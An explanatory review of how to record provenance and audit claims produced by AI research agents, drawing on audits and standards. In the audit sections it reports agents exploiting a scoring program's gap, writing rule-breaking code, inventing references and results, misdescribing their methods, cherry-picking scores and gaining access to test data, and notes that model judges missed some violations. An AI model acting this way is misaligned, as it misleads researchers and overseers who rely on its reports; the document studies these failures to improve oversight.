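# Tracking the provenance and expiry of conclusions produced by automated research agents

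## What do research agents conclude, and why keep a record of it?

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research with little human direction, such as searching the literature, running code, interpreting the output and writing up the result. Almost all current research agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent uses tools to work toward a goal, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, treat that choice as the defining criterion, so a system does not count if a person directs every step.

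Automated research is older than language models. In 2009 a robot scientist named Adam became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own, in the genetics of yeast. Its builders had it log its hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form. Provenance is the record of what a claim or file came from, which process produced it, who ran that process and when. Later systems do far more of the research, but many publish less of that record. Ding and colleagues reviewed 24 runnable systems, 22 of them from the language-model era, and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

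### How the loop works

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of The AI Scientist, a research agent that writes machine learning papers. The agent's language model first proposes research directions and writes a rationale and an experimental plan for each. The agent then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and drops any idea too close to published work. It writes the code for the experiments, runs it, fixes errors and plots the results. After each experiment, the model writes notes on what happened, like entries in a lab journal. It uses these notes and the plots to fill in a blank conference template, section by section. Finally, an automated reviewer uses a model to write five reviews, then weighs them in a final pass and accepts or rejects the paper.

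In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) find much the same sequence of planning, execution, synthesis and review across research agents in general, and they worry about how errors carry through it. An error in the plan affects what the agent searches for, runs and writes. The reviewing agent often works from the same evidence as the writing agent, so it can confirm that the draft is consistent and still miss an error introduced several steps earlier.

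In 2025 Yamada and colleagues hand-picked three of The AI Scientist's most promising papers and submitted them to a workshop at a major machine learning conference, where one scored above the acceptance threshold. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a system built at Google, attempted 107 problems from papers at leading conferences and beat the published method on 86. It also removes parts of its own method to see which of them matter, and runs new experiments to answer objections from a simulated reviewer. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), a system from Stanford, leaves more to people. It investigates one hypothesis at a time, and between rounds a scientist can choose, edit or replace the next one.

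This kind of research no longer needs a large laboratory or a purpose-built system. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an off-the-shelf coding agent written instructions and let it pick its own questions. Five runs on a laptop produced five complete papers without human research input, and AI reviewers judged them to be at or near workshop level.

At the other end of the scale, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the company's own use at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person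 four to eight hours.

### Claims and documents

The loop usually ends in a document, which is hard to trust or distrust as a whole. Queen and colleagues report, among other results, that homeowners' insurance premiums in Florida rose 83% from 2013 to 2023, and that a model for identifying relatively nearby galaxies scored 0.971 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A fault in the insurance data would invalidate the Florida figure but wouldn't affect the galaxy score. Anyone who can only mark the whole paper as sound or unsound would have to reject both results.

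The better unit is the claim, a single checkable statement in an agent's output. People can check, date and withdraw one claim without changing the others. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) reach the same view in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* by considering how research is reviewed. A machine can check a single claim, and an auditor can sample from a thousand of them, but neither method works on a fifty-page paper.

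The wording of a claim determines what could overturn it. "Premiums rose 83% from 2013 to 2023" gives a quantity and a period, so it will stand unless somebody finds a mistake in the data or the analysis. Queen and colleagues also report that the burden of insurance is growing more regressive. The lowest income quartile spent 4.9% of its income on insurance in 2018 and 6.6% in 2023, while the highest went from 1.0% to 1.2%. Those four figures are as fixed as the 83%, but another year of data could show that the burden is no longer growing more regressive.

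### Four questions about one claim

In an invented example, a research agent is looking for ways to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. It reports claim C, that training method M lowers model X's sycophancy rate on benchmark B from 40% to 25%. The agent trained one saved checkpoint of X (a copy of the model at a particular moment in its training) with M three times, using a different random seed each time but the same version of the dataset and the code. It cited one published paper as its evidence that a score on B reflects how sycophantic a model is in ordinary use.

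Some weeks later another agent reports claim D, which recommends M for a larger model. That agent ran no experiment on the larger model and based D entirely on C.

Someone who comes across C might want to know where it came from, whether anyone has altered the record, whether the result can be reproduced, and whether it still holds. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

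The provenance of C consists of the dataset version, the code version, the checkpoint, the three runs and the paper. A log of the agent's actions covers only part of this. It might list forty scripts and a dozen downloaded papers in the order the agent used them, without connecting the 25% to the three runs that produced it. Rasheed and colleagues regard that missing connection as the main burden on a careful reader, who has to trace which passage supports which sentence in a report that the agent produced in minutes.

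The record may also have changed since the runs finished. A person might have edited a 28 to a 25, or an agent tidying its files might have overwritten one run with another. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can reveal such a change, but it can't show whether 25% was right in the first place.

Reproducing the result means running the same code on the same data and getting 25% again. Testing the claim on new data is called replication, and it is a harder and more informative test. A worthless result can still be reproduced. If the code counts refusals to answer as honest answers, for example, it will make that mistake on every run and produce 25% each time.

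Later events can also affect C. The maintainers of B might find that a fifth of its questions have wrong answer keys, the developer of X might replace it with a new version, or the journal might retract the cited paper. A retraction would remove evidence without implying that C is false, so C could still be true. But the paper would no longer support treating the benchmark score as a sign of anything beyond performance on B, and anyone who relied on C for that purpose would want to know.

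In one case, agents working for Gusev and Bernal Neira built a program that computes bounds for optimization problems, together with certificates that a separate program can check. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark models, but a later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the checker, replayed every record and withdrew the claim, keeping the old records so that others could follow the change. Of the original bounds, 188 survived the replay, and a new campaign certified 203. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the records, and rerunning the original checker would presumably have returned 269 again, but the claim still failed. The lost bounds may still be correct, since the audit found bad justifications but no wrong bound.

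### Why volume matters

A scientist who writes a few papers a year can keep much of this in a notebook and in memory, but agents produce too much for that. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave ordinary coding agents a topic or a field, a collection of papers and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, on subscriptions that cost $800 a month, the agents produced about 1,700 pages of material for 45 potential papers and 8 experimental programmes. If each item took three working days to review, an assumption that Gusev and Bernal Neira think is more likely too low than too high, one person would need about 160 working days to review everything. They found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. That makes the backlog harder to deal with, because they could have ignored it if the work were worthless.

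The gap between the work of producing a result and the work of checking it is widest when the test needs a laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés asked an agent named Co-Scientist how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, a problem his team had already solved but not yet published. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first was the answer his team had taken most of a decade to work out. Without those years of work, it would have been one of five plausible ideas. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, add that many discoveries involve long chains of smaller hypotheses, each needing its own test, so the amount of checking grows with the length of the chain.

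Mathematics is the main exception. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand of its agents had proved, in 88 hours, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that it took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and check it there. Someone still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches the paper's claim, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

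One answer to the backlog is to have agents do the checking as well. Gusev and Bernal Neira take this idea seriously, with some reason, because agents found every known error in their corpus before any person had looked at it. But models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. In one study they cite, a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about two independent votes. Agents also can't check C any better than a person can if the dataset version behind it is lost.

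The volume of results matters more because agents use earlier results as premises for later ones. After each round of DiscoveryAgent's work, a group of agents merges the new findings into a written memory report and removes what seems redundant. The agent that proposes the next hypothesis then reads that report. ScientistTwo uses the traces of its earlier attempts, including failures, to generate its next batch of ideas. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a research loop for robot navigation that carries prior findings and failed explanations from batch to batch in structured records. Such memory helps agents avoid repeating their own dead ends, but it also means a wrong finding can influence the work long after the round that produced it.

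Even if each finding is very likely to be right, a conclusion that depends on many findings can easily depend on a false one. Suppose that each finding in an agent's memory has a 95% chance of being right, and that a later conclusion needs ten of them to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With twenty findings, it is about 36%. These figures are not estimates of how often agents are wrong, because real errors are not independent and a conclusion can be true even if one of its premises is false.

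A good record makes this kind of trouble easier to repair. During one DiscoveryAgent project, the auditing agents found that the system had gained access to the test data while still developing its model, which would have made the model look better than it was. Because the system saves a checkpoint at every step, Queen and colleagues could find the round in which this happened, return to an earlier state, block the access and rerun only the affected research.

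Claim D is harder to repair, because it may be in a different document from C, written by a different agent for a different team. Agents already do research on making AI systems behave as intended, where a recommendation like D could influence how a developer trains its next model. Unless someone recorded that D depends on C, a person who withdraws C can find D only by reading everything the agents have written since.

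## How often do agents' reports depart from their own evidence?

Agents' reports often depart from their own evidence, though the rate depends on the agent and on what the auditor compares. In *ScientistOne*, Google researchers Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers written by five research agents, one of which, also called ScientistOne, was their own. Each of the other four showed at least one systematic failure.

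The Chain-of-Evidence standard requires every claim to trace back through recorded steps to a source. A citation must refer to a real paper whose content matches the report's description of it, a number must appear in a log or similar output, and a described method must be implemented in code. A conclusion must follow from the claims that support it.

The audit tests part of this with four checks. The auditors reran each paper's submitted code with the benchmark's official scoring program and compared the score with the paper's main result. They allowed a difference of 1% or three standard deviations across five reruns (as a share of the mean), whichever was larger. Several language-model judges read the code and voted on whether it broke rules, for example by hard-coding answers. The auditors also looked up every bibliography entry in scholarly databases. Model judges then compared each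 method section with the code and flagged a mismatch only if the paper described a fundamentally different algorithm.

Each agent made three attempts at each of five computer systems problems, such as sending data cheaply between clouds. All the agents used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The counts below are from the paper's May 2026 text. *Science One Framework*, a July blog post by Meng and Pfister (2026), gives the same total of 75 papers.

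| Research agent | Score did not match | Code broke the rules | References that do not exist | Paper described a different method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 10 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 7 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 1 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 10 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 3 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 3 of 15 |
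| ScientistOne | 0 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 1 of 15 |

The score check covers only 12 papers per agent because one problem's score depends partly on running time, which varies with the hardware.

Across the four outside agents, 38% of scores did not match, 8% of references did not exist and 58% of method sections described something other than the code. The AI Scientist v2 distorts some of these totals because its default instructions assume the task is to train a neural network. On these problems, it tended to build its own tuning loops around the scoring program, which broke the rules and confused the method judges. Meng and colleagues advise excluding it from comparisons of rule-breaking and method descriptions. Without it, only 1 of 45 papers broke the rules, but 25 still misdescribed their method.

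### Can a team audit its own system?

The same team designed the standard, the audit and ScientistOne, the agent that did best. ScientistOne checks its drafts against their sources and discards solutions that look like rule-breaking before choosing the best one. It takes its references from Semantic Scholar, one of the databases the auditors search. These are sensible design choices, but they mean that ScientistOne's papers have already passed similar tests before the audit.

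ScientistOne's clean record on rule violations is its least secure result. One problem rewards arranging a table so that a language model can reuse text it has already processed. The scoring program counted rows and characters but never checked that values stayed in their own columns, and code from AI-Researcher, DeepScientist and ScientistOne exploited the gap. A majority of the five model judges flagged AI-Researcher's code, but only two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's. If the exploit had counted as a violation each time, all three agents would have one. Meng and colleagues disclose this, to their credit, but it also shows that a vote among model judges can miss violations.

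People confirmed every failure found by the checks on scores, rules and references. Nobody estimated how many failures the checks missed, and Meng and colleagues think the true failure rates are probably higher for every system.

The comparison is also weakened by the fact that no outside group had designed its agent for this benchmark. Google's team had to adapt each one, and patched 16 to 19 source files in two cases. Some of AutoResearchClaw's scores did not match on the rerun because helper files its code needed were missing, or because the code came with a slightly different scoring program. Its developers might have fixed both problems. The audit is therefore good evidence that the other agents' papers contain these failures, but establishing the size of ScientistOne's lead would require an outside audit.

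### Invented evidence

The failures are of three kinds: agents invent evidence, cite real evidence that does not support the claim, or drop caveats between steps.

Invented references are the easiest to count. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote their bibliographies from the model's memory, and 21% of DeepScientist's entries and 9% of AI-Researcher's matched no real publication. The AI Scientist v2 and ScientistOne retrieve references from a database, and neither invented any. AutoResearchClaw's three failures are one entry, repeated in three papers, that gives the wrong title for a real 2013 paper. The mistake comes from a list that a person compiled, so "hallucination" is too strong a word for it.

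Agents also report methods they didn't use. AutoResearchClaw writes its code and its paper in separate phases, and the writing agent never sees how the code works. One of its papers described a compact encoding for detecting conflicts between database transactions and a formula for estimating costs with little computation. The code contained neither; it used ordinary Python sets and ran the full simulator at every step. The score in the paper was within about 3% of the score from a rerun, so a reader who checked only the score would have found little wrong.

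Earlier agents did worse. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked the first version of The AI Scientist, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to reduce the energy that recommender systems use. Coding errors stopped five of its twelve experiments from running. The other seven each produced a paper, and four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The agent's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven, partly because they relied on one small dataset, but it missed the serious faults. The test used only one dataset and one template.

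That evaluation is now out of date. In Google's audit, all 75 runs eventually produced code and a finished paper, although 16 needed at least one retry after a technical failure. The newer AI Scientist no longer generates fake references. Models and agent designs improved at the same time, so it is hard to say which contributed more.

### Real evidence that does not support the claim

The AI Scientist v2 still reported the wrong scores. In four of its seven mismatches, the writing model had received results from every stage of the project and took a number from a different experiment. One paper reported 25.39 when the final code had scored 22.79. The higher score came from an ablation, a run that removes or changes one component to see how much it matters. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but in one of the four cases the paper reported a lower score than its code had produced,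 which looks more like a mix-up.

Other agents misread numbers from their own runs. AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark scored from 0 to 1, because it used an internal measure instead of the official one. DeepScientist treated higher values as better on a metric where lower is better, so it presented the worst result as the best.

Citations can fail in the same way when a real paper doesn't support the sentence that cites it, and looking the paper up in a database won't reveal this. Rasheed and colleagues cite an audit called DeepTRACE, which found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across deep research tools, agents that search for sources and write reports with references. Rasheed and colleagues blame the way these tools search. A search for evidence that treatment X reduces symptom Y will return papers that mention both, including papers that found no effect.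 The tools in that audit date from before February 2026, and newer ones may do better. Unsupported citations seem to be a bigger problem than invented ones, since even the worst agent in Google's audit invented only about a fifth of its references.

It can take years to settle whether laboratory evidence supports a claim. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) presented the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Software chose the recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The A-Lab then measured each product by X-ray diffraction, which reveals how atoms are arranged in a crystal, and software interpreted the patterns. In 17 days, it reportedly made 41 novel compounds out of 58 attempted.

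Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected publicly. Chemistry World (2024) reported that Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied with more data. Ceder conceded that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Palgrave then worked with a group at Princeton on a full reanalysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Among the 36 products that it had classed as full successes, they found errors in 35, and some had more than one:

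- In 18 cases, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern too poorly to prove anything.
- In 24, nothing showed that the A-Lab had made the predicted compound and not a known relative.
- In 8, the A-Lab team had fitted the data with a different structure from the one predicted.
- In 3, the compound was already in the standard database.

Most of the problems came from known compounds related to the predicted ones. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals different elements often share positions at random, and X-rays sometimes can't distinguish the two arrangements. Five of the claimed discoveries were probably compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s, related to the pigment Naples yellow.

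*Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) appeared in January 2026, more than two years after the original article. The team removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-examined the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the original article also stated that, to the best of the team's knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports. The article is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), and its reported success rate has fallen from 71% to 63%.

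The 36 confirmed compounds do not refute the critics, because the A-Lab could have made most of its targets without discovering anything. The corrected article counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, but Leeman and colleagues point out that such a version is often a known compound. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) suggest linking a claim of novelty to the sample, the database entry and the threshold behind it, which would have made the difference between synthesis and discovery clear much earlier.

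Leeman and colleagues also object that the A-Lab looked for evidence of the new compound without ruling out known ones. Newer agents make a similar mistake. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulations of real laboratories, includes 16 failed runs by Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, on tasks that need experiments. In 12 of them, the agent adopted a mechanism without testing it against the alternative, relied on weak early results, or used up a scarce material too soon. In the other four, it went wrong in interpreting the results or writing the report. On tasks that charge for experiments, Opus 5.5 spent nearly its whole budget in 63% of successful runs but only 24% of failed ones. The failed runs often ended with money left, though perhaps not enough for the missing test.

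### Caveats lost between steps

Agents sometimes start with the right plan or data but leave the conclusion's limitations out of the final report. In Beel and colleagues' test, The AI Scientist planned to try four settings of a method that saves energy by repeating an evaluation fewer times, but its code used one setting throughout and never reran the standard method for comparison. The new method then appeared to perform better, although by design it can only save energy. Rasheed and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to memory, because the agent keeps its plan only as text in a growing context, where later steps can easily miss it.

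Another of the papers claimed that its algorithm was energy-efficient. Its evidence was higher accuracy, which was not the goal, and a drop in training time from 116 seconds to 115. Memory use rose, and the paper discussed neither the increase nor whether a one-second difference was meaningful. Beel and colleagues concluded that the result contradicted the experiment's stated aim.

ScientistOne reduces this risk by tying each number in a draft to a line in the experiment log. Of the 639 numbers its verifier extracted, 627 matched the log to within 5%, and most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as the "80GB" in a description of a chip. Wording is harder to check. Three ScientistOne papers on the same problem received 1, 3 and 8 out of 10 from an automated reviewer. Meng and colleagues found exaggerated claims, such as "near-optimal", in rejected papers and more restrained descriptions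 of the same data in accepted ones.

People also get details wrong. Rasheed and colleagues describe the energy case as one in which neural networks needed more computation, but Beel and colleagues had used a simple recommendation algorithm, and its training time fell slightly. In their blog post, Meng and Pfister cite "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of rival agents exaggerating their methods. But the research paper attributes that example to ScientistOne, whose code in that case was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model.

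## What must a record contain for a stranger to check a claim?

Google's auditors could compare each paper with its code and logs because they had run the agents themselves. A stranger, someone who took no part in the research and can't ask whoever did, has only what the agent left behind. To check a claim, the stranger has to find the files, learn what process produced them, and see which evidence the agent relied on for each sentence. Standards for describing files and processes have existed for more than ten years. The link from sentence to evidence is harder to record, and nobody has settled how research agents should record it.

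### Files, processes and responsibility

The usual starting point is PROV, a general model for describing provenance. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, adopted it in 2013. *PROV-DM* (W3C, 2013) describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

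PROV uses named relations to connect files, runs and agents. Claim C, an invented example, is that method M lowers model X's sycophancy rate on benchmark B from 40% to 25%. The results file for this claim "was generated by" a training run, and the run "used" a dataset and a checkpoint. The run "was associated with" a research agent, which "acted on behalf of" the team that deployed it. The last relation matters because the team keeps some responsibility for work it delegates to software. Together these relations form a provenance graph, which a stranger can follow from the results file back to the data.

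The "fixed aspects" matter because a thing that keeps changing has no single history. In W3C's example, a car driven from Boston to Cambridge may count as two entities, the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge. Likewise, the version of benchmark B that the agent downloaded and a later version with corrected answer keys are separate entities, so "benchmark B" is too vague for C's record.

PROV is least helpful for determining what influenced what. If an artist mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, the activity of painting used that paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. W3C concludes that use followed by production is necessary but not sufficient for derivation, and leaves others to decide when derivation has occurred. Similarly, if a research agent opens a dozen papers before writing a paragraph, a stranger can't tell from a list of those papers which ones the paragraph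 derives from.

### Packages and datasets

A graph that points to missing files is of little use. RO-Crate is a format for packaging research files with descriptions of the files and how they relate, for example that a script uses a certain spreadsheet or that a workflow produced a certain figure. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* explains that earlier formats needed a lot of supporting software and that each tended to suit only one platform. Version 1.2 of RO-Crate added a standard way for one package to refer to another (eScience Lab, *RO-Crate specification 1.2 released*, 2025). Claim D, which recommends M for a larger model because of C, could then point to C's package instead of just repeating the 25%. Version 1.3 is now the long-term release, according to the *RO-Crate Specification*.

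Besides a dataset's file name and hash, a stranger needs to know who collected the data, how they did it, and on what terms others may use it. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, in which a dataset's makers answer a set of questions in prose. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, records details such as a dataset's licence and file structure in a form that software can read. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published standards with fields for a dataset's source, history and intended use.

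For C, the origin of the training data matters because if the data included questions from benchmark B, the fall from 40% to 25% might only reflect practice on the test. If the data's licence forbids redistribution, the team can put only a reference and a hash in the package, and a stranger will have to get the data separately.

### Prompts, model calls and the cost of recording them

PROV was finished long before language models began choosing their own next steps. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it to cover such models. The extension links each use of a tool to the language model calls that informed it, and each call to its prompt, its response, and details of the model such as its provider and temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is).

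Souza and colleagues tried this on a workflow that imitates a metal 3D-printing system under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the effects of different control settings, and GPT-4o picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad decision can affect every later layer. A user can trace a suspicious decision through the graph, back to the exact prompt and response or forward to the layers it affected. The preliminary evaluation showed which questions can be answered with the graph, but it didn't test whether people find more errors with it.

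All this can be recorded from inside the agent or from outside it. Souza and colleagues add recording code to the agent's own tools and model calls. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which presents an open-source research assistant, favours watching from outside, so that the record doesn't depend on what the agent declares. Outside observers can still miss activity. For example, the one described in *ExecWeave* (2026) checks a computer at intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and finishes between checks. If that process wrote a file, another process may appear to be the only one that could have written it.

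The first common objection to full records is that observation can also take a lot of time and computing resources. In ExecWeave's tests, it added substantial running time to all three workloads and used more memory and storage. *ExecWeave* concludes that this overhead may be acceptable for debugging or investigating an incident, but that nobody should describe it as generally low.

Rasheed and colleagues reply that checking by hand takes more work than keeping a graph, and they cite agents that became cheaper to run and more successful with graph-based memory. That evidence is only partly relevant, because those graphs helped agents finish tasks, whereas an audit graph has to help a person afterwards. A better answer is to record less about most things. Yin and colleagues suggest lightweight identifiers and hashes for most files, with detailed links to evidence only for selected claims.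 C would deserve detailed links, since another recommendation depends on it, but a scratch file probably wouldn't.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) adds that agents can do much of the work of organising a record. If so, the main concern is the reader's time, and a longer log can take up more of it.

### Why a complete log is not enough

Yin and colleagues give an illustration in which a run of just over six hours leaves an accurate log of more than 800 events. But the log doesn't identify any scientific claim or connect one to a measurement. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes the same problem as a difference between visibility and auditability. A log lists events in chronological order, but a reviewer usually starts with a conclusion and works backward.

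Even a log that includes every citation leaves much of the work undone. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, separates five conditions that current systems often confuse:

- The sentence has a citation.
- The source is on the right topic.
- The source supports the sentence.
- The source contradicts the sentence.
- The report leaves out relevant evidence.

A log can show that C's agent cited a paper about benchmark B, but not whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it. Missing evidence is even harder to detect, because the agent may never have looked for it.

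LEDGER tries to rebuild the links after a coding agent's session has ended. It copies the session transcript unchanged, then a language model groups the entries into pieces of work and labels the connections between them, such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". In one example, an agent added a function to a Python library and reported that its tests passed. The resulting graph showed two rounds of testing, one covering the main behaviour and another after the agent noticed and fixed a problem with missing inputs. The agent's final message did not show which test covered what.

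The transcript in LEDGER is a faithful copy, but the connections are a model's interpretation. Kim and colleagues warn that these connections can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original entries one click away. They demonstrate the system on only two sessions and don't measure whether it makes reviewers faster or more accurate. It would be safer for the agent to record each connection when it writes the sentence. ScientistOne does this under the Chain-of-Evidence standard when it ties a number to a line in the experiment log.

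### Publishing one claim at a time

Scientists had a format for single claims well before research agents appeared. A nanopublication is a small, machine-readable record that others can cite by itself. It contains one claim, the claim's provenance, and publication information such as the author, date and licence. By 2019 a handful of researchers had published more than ten million nanopublications in the life sciences.

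Nobody can edit or delete a nanopublication once it is published. According to Knowledge Pixels' *If I find an error in a nanopublication* (2026), authors who find a mistake can either retract the original, by publishing a second, very small nanopublication that marks it as retracted, or supersede it with a corrected version that is identified as its successor. The original stays readable either way, although search tools may hide it. The help page is itself a nanopublication that supersedes an earlier version.

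A retraction is valid only if its author signs it with the same cryptographic key as the original. The Python library nanopub, which publishes these records, normally blocks users from retracting someone else's record. A user can override this, but the retraction still isn't valid and the original stays in the default search results. Anyone other than the author who finds an error has to publish a comment or correction alongside the claim.

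This rule stops people from withdrawing their rivals' claims, but it could be awkward for research agents. If a temporary agent signed C with its own key and nobody kept the key after the run, nobody could validly retract C. The team that deployed the agent should hold the key, which also places responsibility with the team, as PROV's "acted on behalf of" relation suggests. Retracting C wouldn't affect D, which needs a separate mechanism.

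The format also permits very thin records. The provenance of that help page is only its author's identity, which is enough for a help page but would be useless for C. *Traxia* (2026), a proposal for a publishing system for agents, would require every claim to include the steps of reasoning from evidence to conclusion. Those steps might help a reader follow the argument, but a model's account of its reasoning doesn't always match what it did, so Kim and colleagues prefer that reviewers inspect recorded actions.

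### Four measures of a record

The Auditable Autonomous Research standard, which Rasheed and colleagues proposed in February 2026, has four measures of how full a record is. The measures rely on a graph in which sources lead to reasoning steps, which lead to claims.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with a made-up report on whether language models answer more accurately when they can look up documents. The report draws on four sources and makes three claims: that accuracy rises by 14–18%, that the method is preferable for all factual tasks, and that the gains hold across model sizes and subjects. The table shows the scores for an agent that draws claims directly from sources without recording its reasoning. The original example gives no minutes, so those in the last row are an addition.

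| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts in the evidence that the report discloses ÷ all conflicts in the evidence | 0 ÷ 2 = 0 |
| Audit effort | Total minutes an expert needs to verify a sample of claims ÷ claims in the sample | (4 + 10 + 16) ÷ 3 = 10 minutes |

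To assess soundness, a language model or similar tool estimates v(c, s) for each citation, a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the source s implies the claim c. The citation counts as sound if the score exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 in the example and can vary by field. A second imaginary agent, which records its reasoning and reports the conflicts, scores 1 on all of the first three measures.

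It is useful to separate coverage from soundness because a report could trace every sentence to a real paper and score 1 on coverage even if none of the papers supported its claims. The scores are also easy to inflate. An agent can raise its coverage by dropping its most interesting claims or by splitting one well-supported finding into five. Contradiction transparency is calculated only from the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that never finds the opposing paper has nothing to disclose. This measure also needs a clearer definition, since the formula counts sources that contradict each other, while the example counts sources that contradict a claim.

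Rasheed and colleagues call an agent auditable only if verifying a claim takes far less effort than generating it. Someone should be able to verify the claim from the report, the graph and the cited sources, without repeating an experiment. This test is demanding, and it gets harder to meet as research gets faster. A check that takes an expert ten minutes is quick compared with a month of laboratory work, but it takes twice as long as a five-minute agent run.

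A single graph also can't show that one claim rests on another, because claims are its endpoints and no arrow may leave them. If claim D rests on claim C, D's graph would have to list C as a source, and somebody would have to connect the two graphs. Rasheed and colleagues report no measurements of real agents, so the standard is best read as a proposal for what to measure.

### Does a fuller record help?

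Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, did test a new kind of record. They argue that a paper leaves out too much for an agent to reproduce the work. Of 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing 23 machine learning papers, the papers fully specified only 45.4%. Their replacement, the Agent-Native Research Artifact, is a folder of files with four layers:

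- The logic layer contains the claims and the plans for testing them. Each claim has a statement, a status, a description of what would prove it false, and a pointer to its proof.
- The code layer contains the software, its settings and the reasons for them.
- The exploration layer is a tree of questions, decisions and experiments, including the dead ends.
- The evidence layer contains the raw results and logs.

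Cross-references link each claim to the experiment that tests it and to the results. During a project, a background process can fill in the folder from the conversation between a researcher and a coding agent. It labels each entry to show whether it came from a person or the AI, and an AI's suggestion keeps that label until the researcher confirms it.

In the first test, Liu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, 450 questions about 23 papers and 7 research tasks. The model answered each question once from the artifact and once from a conventional paper with whatever code was available. Another model graded the answers.

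| What the question was about | Questions | Artifact | Paper and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the paper | 300 | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| Settings that papers often omit | 115 | 92.6% | 67.8% |
| Failed attempts | 35 | 81.4% | 15.7% |
| All questions | 450 | 93.7% | 72.4% |

Much of this gain comes from extra information. Liu and colleagues built the artifacts from the papers and code, but also from experts' checklists and logs of failed runs. The comparison agent received neither the checklists nor the logs, so it had little basis for describing the failures. The fairest comparison is on facts from the 23 real papers, where the answers were available to both sides. The artifact scored 96.7% and the paper 89.8%, a gain of 6.9 points, or about a third of the headline gain of 21 points.

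The second test covered 150 reproduction tasks from 15 papers. The success rate, weighted toward harder tasks, rose from 57.4% with the paper and code to 64.4% with the artifact. The artifact did better on eight papers, worse on two and tied on five, and its lead was largest on the hard tasks. The same caution applies here, perhaps more strongly, because the judge graded the work against the kind of requirements the artifacts had drawn on. Agents invented results in three runs, two with the paper and one with the artifact.

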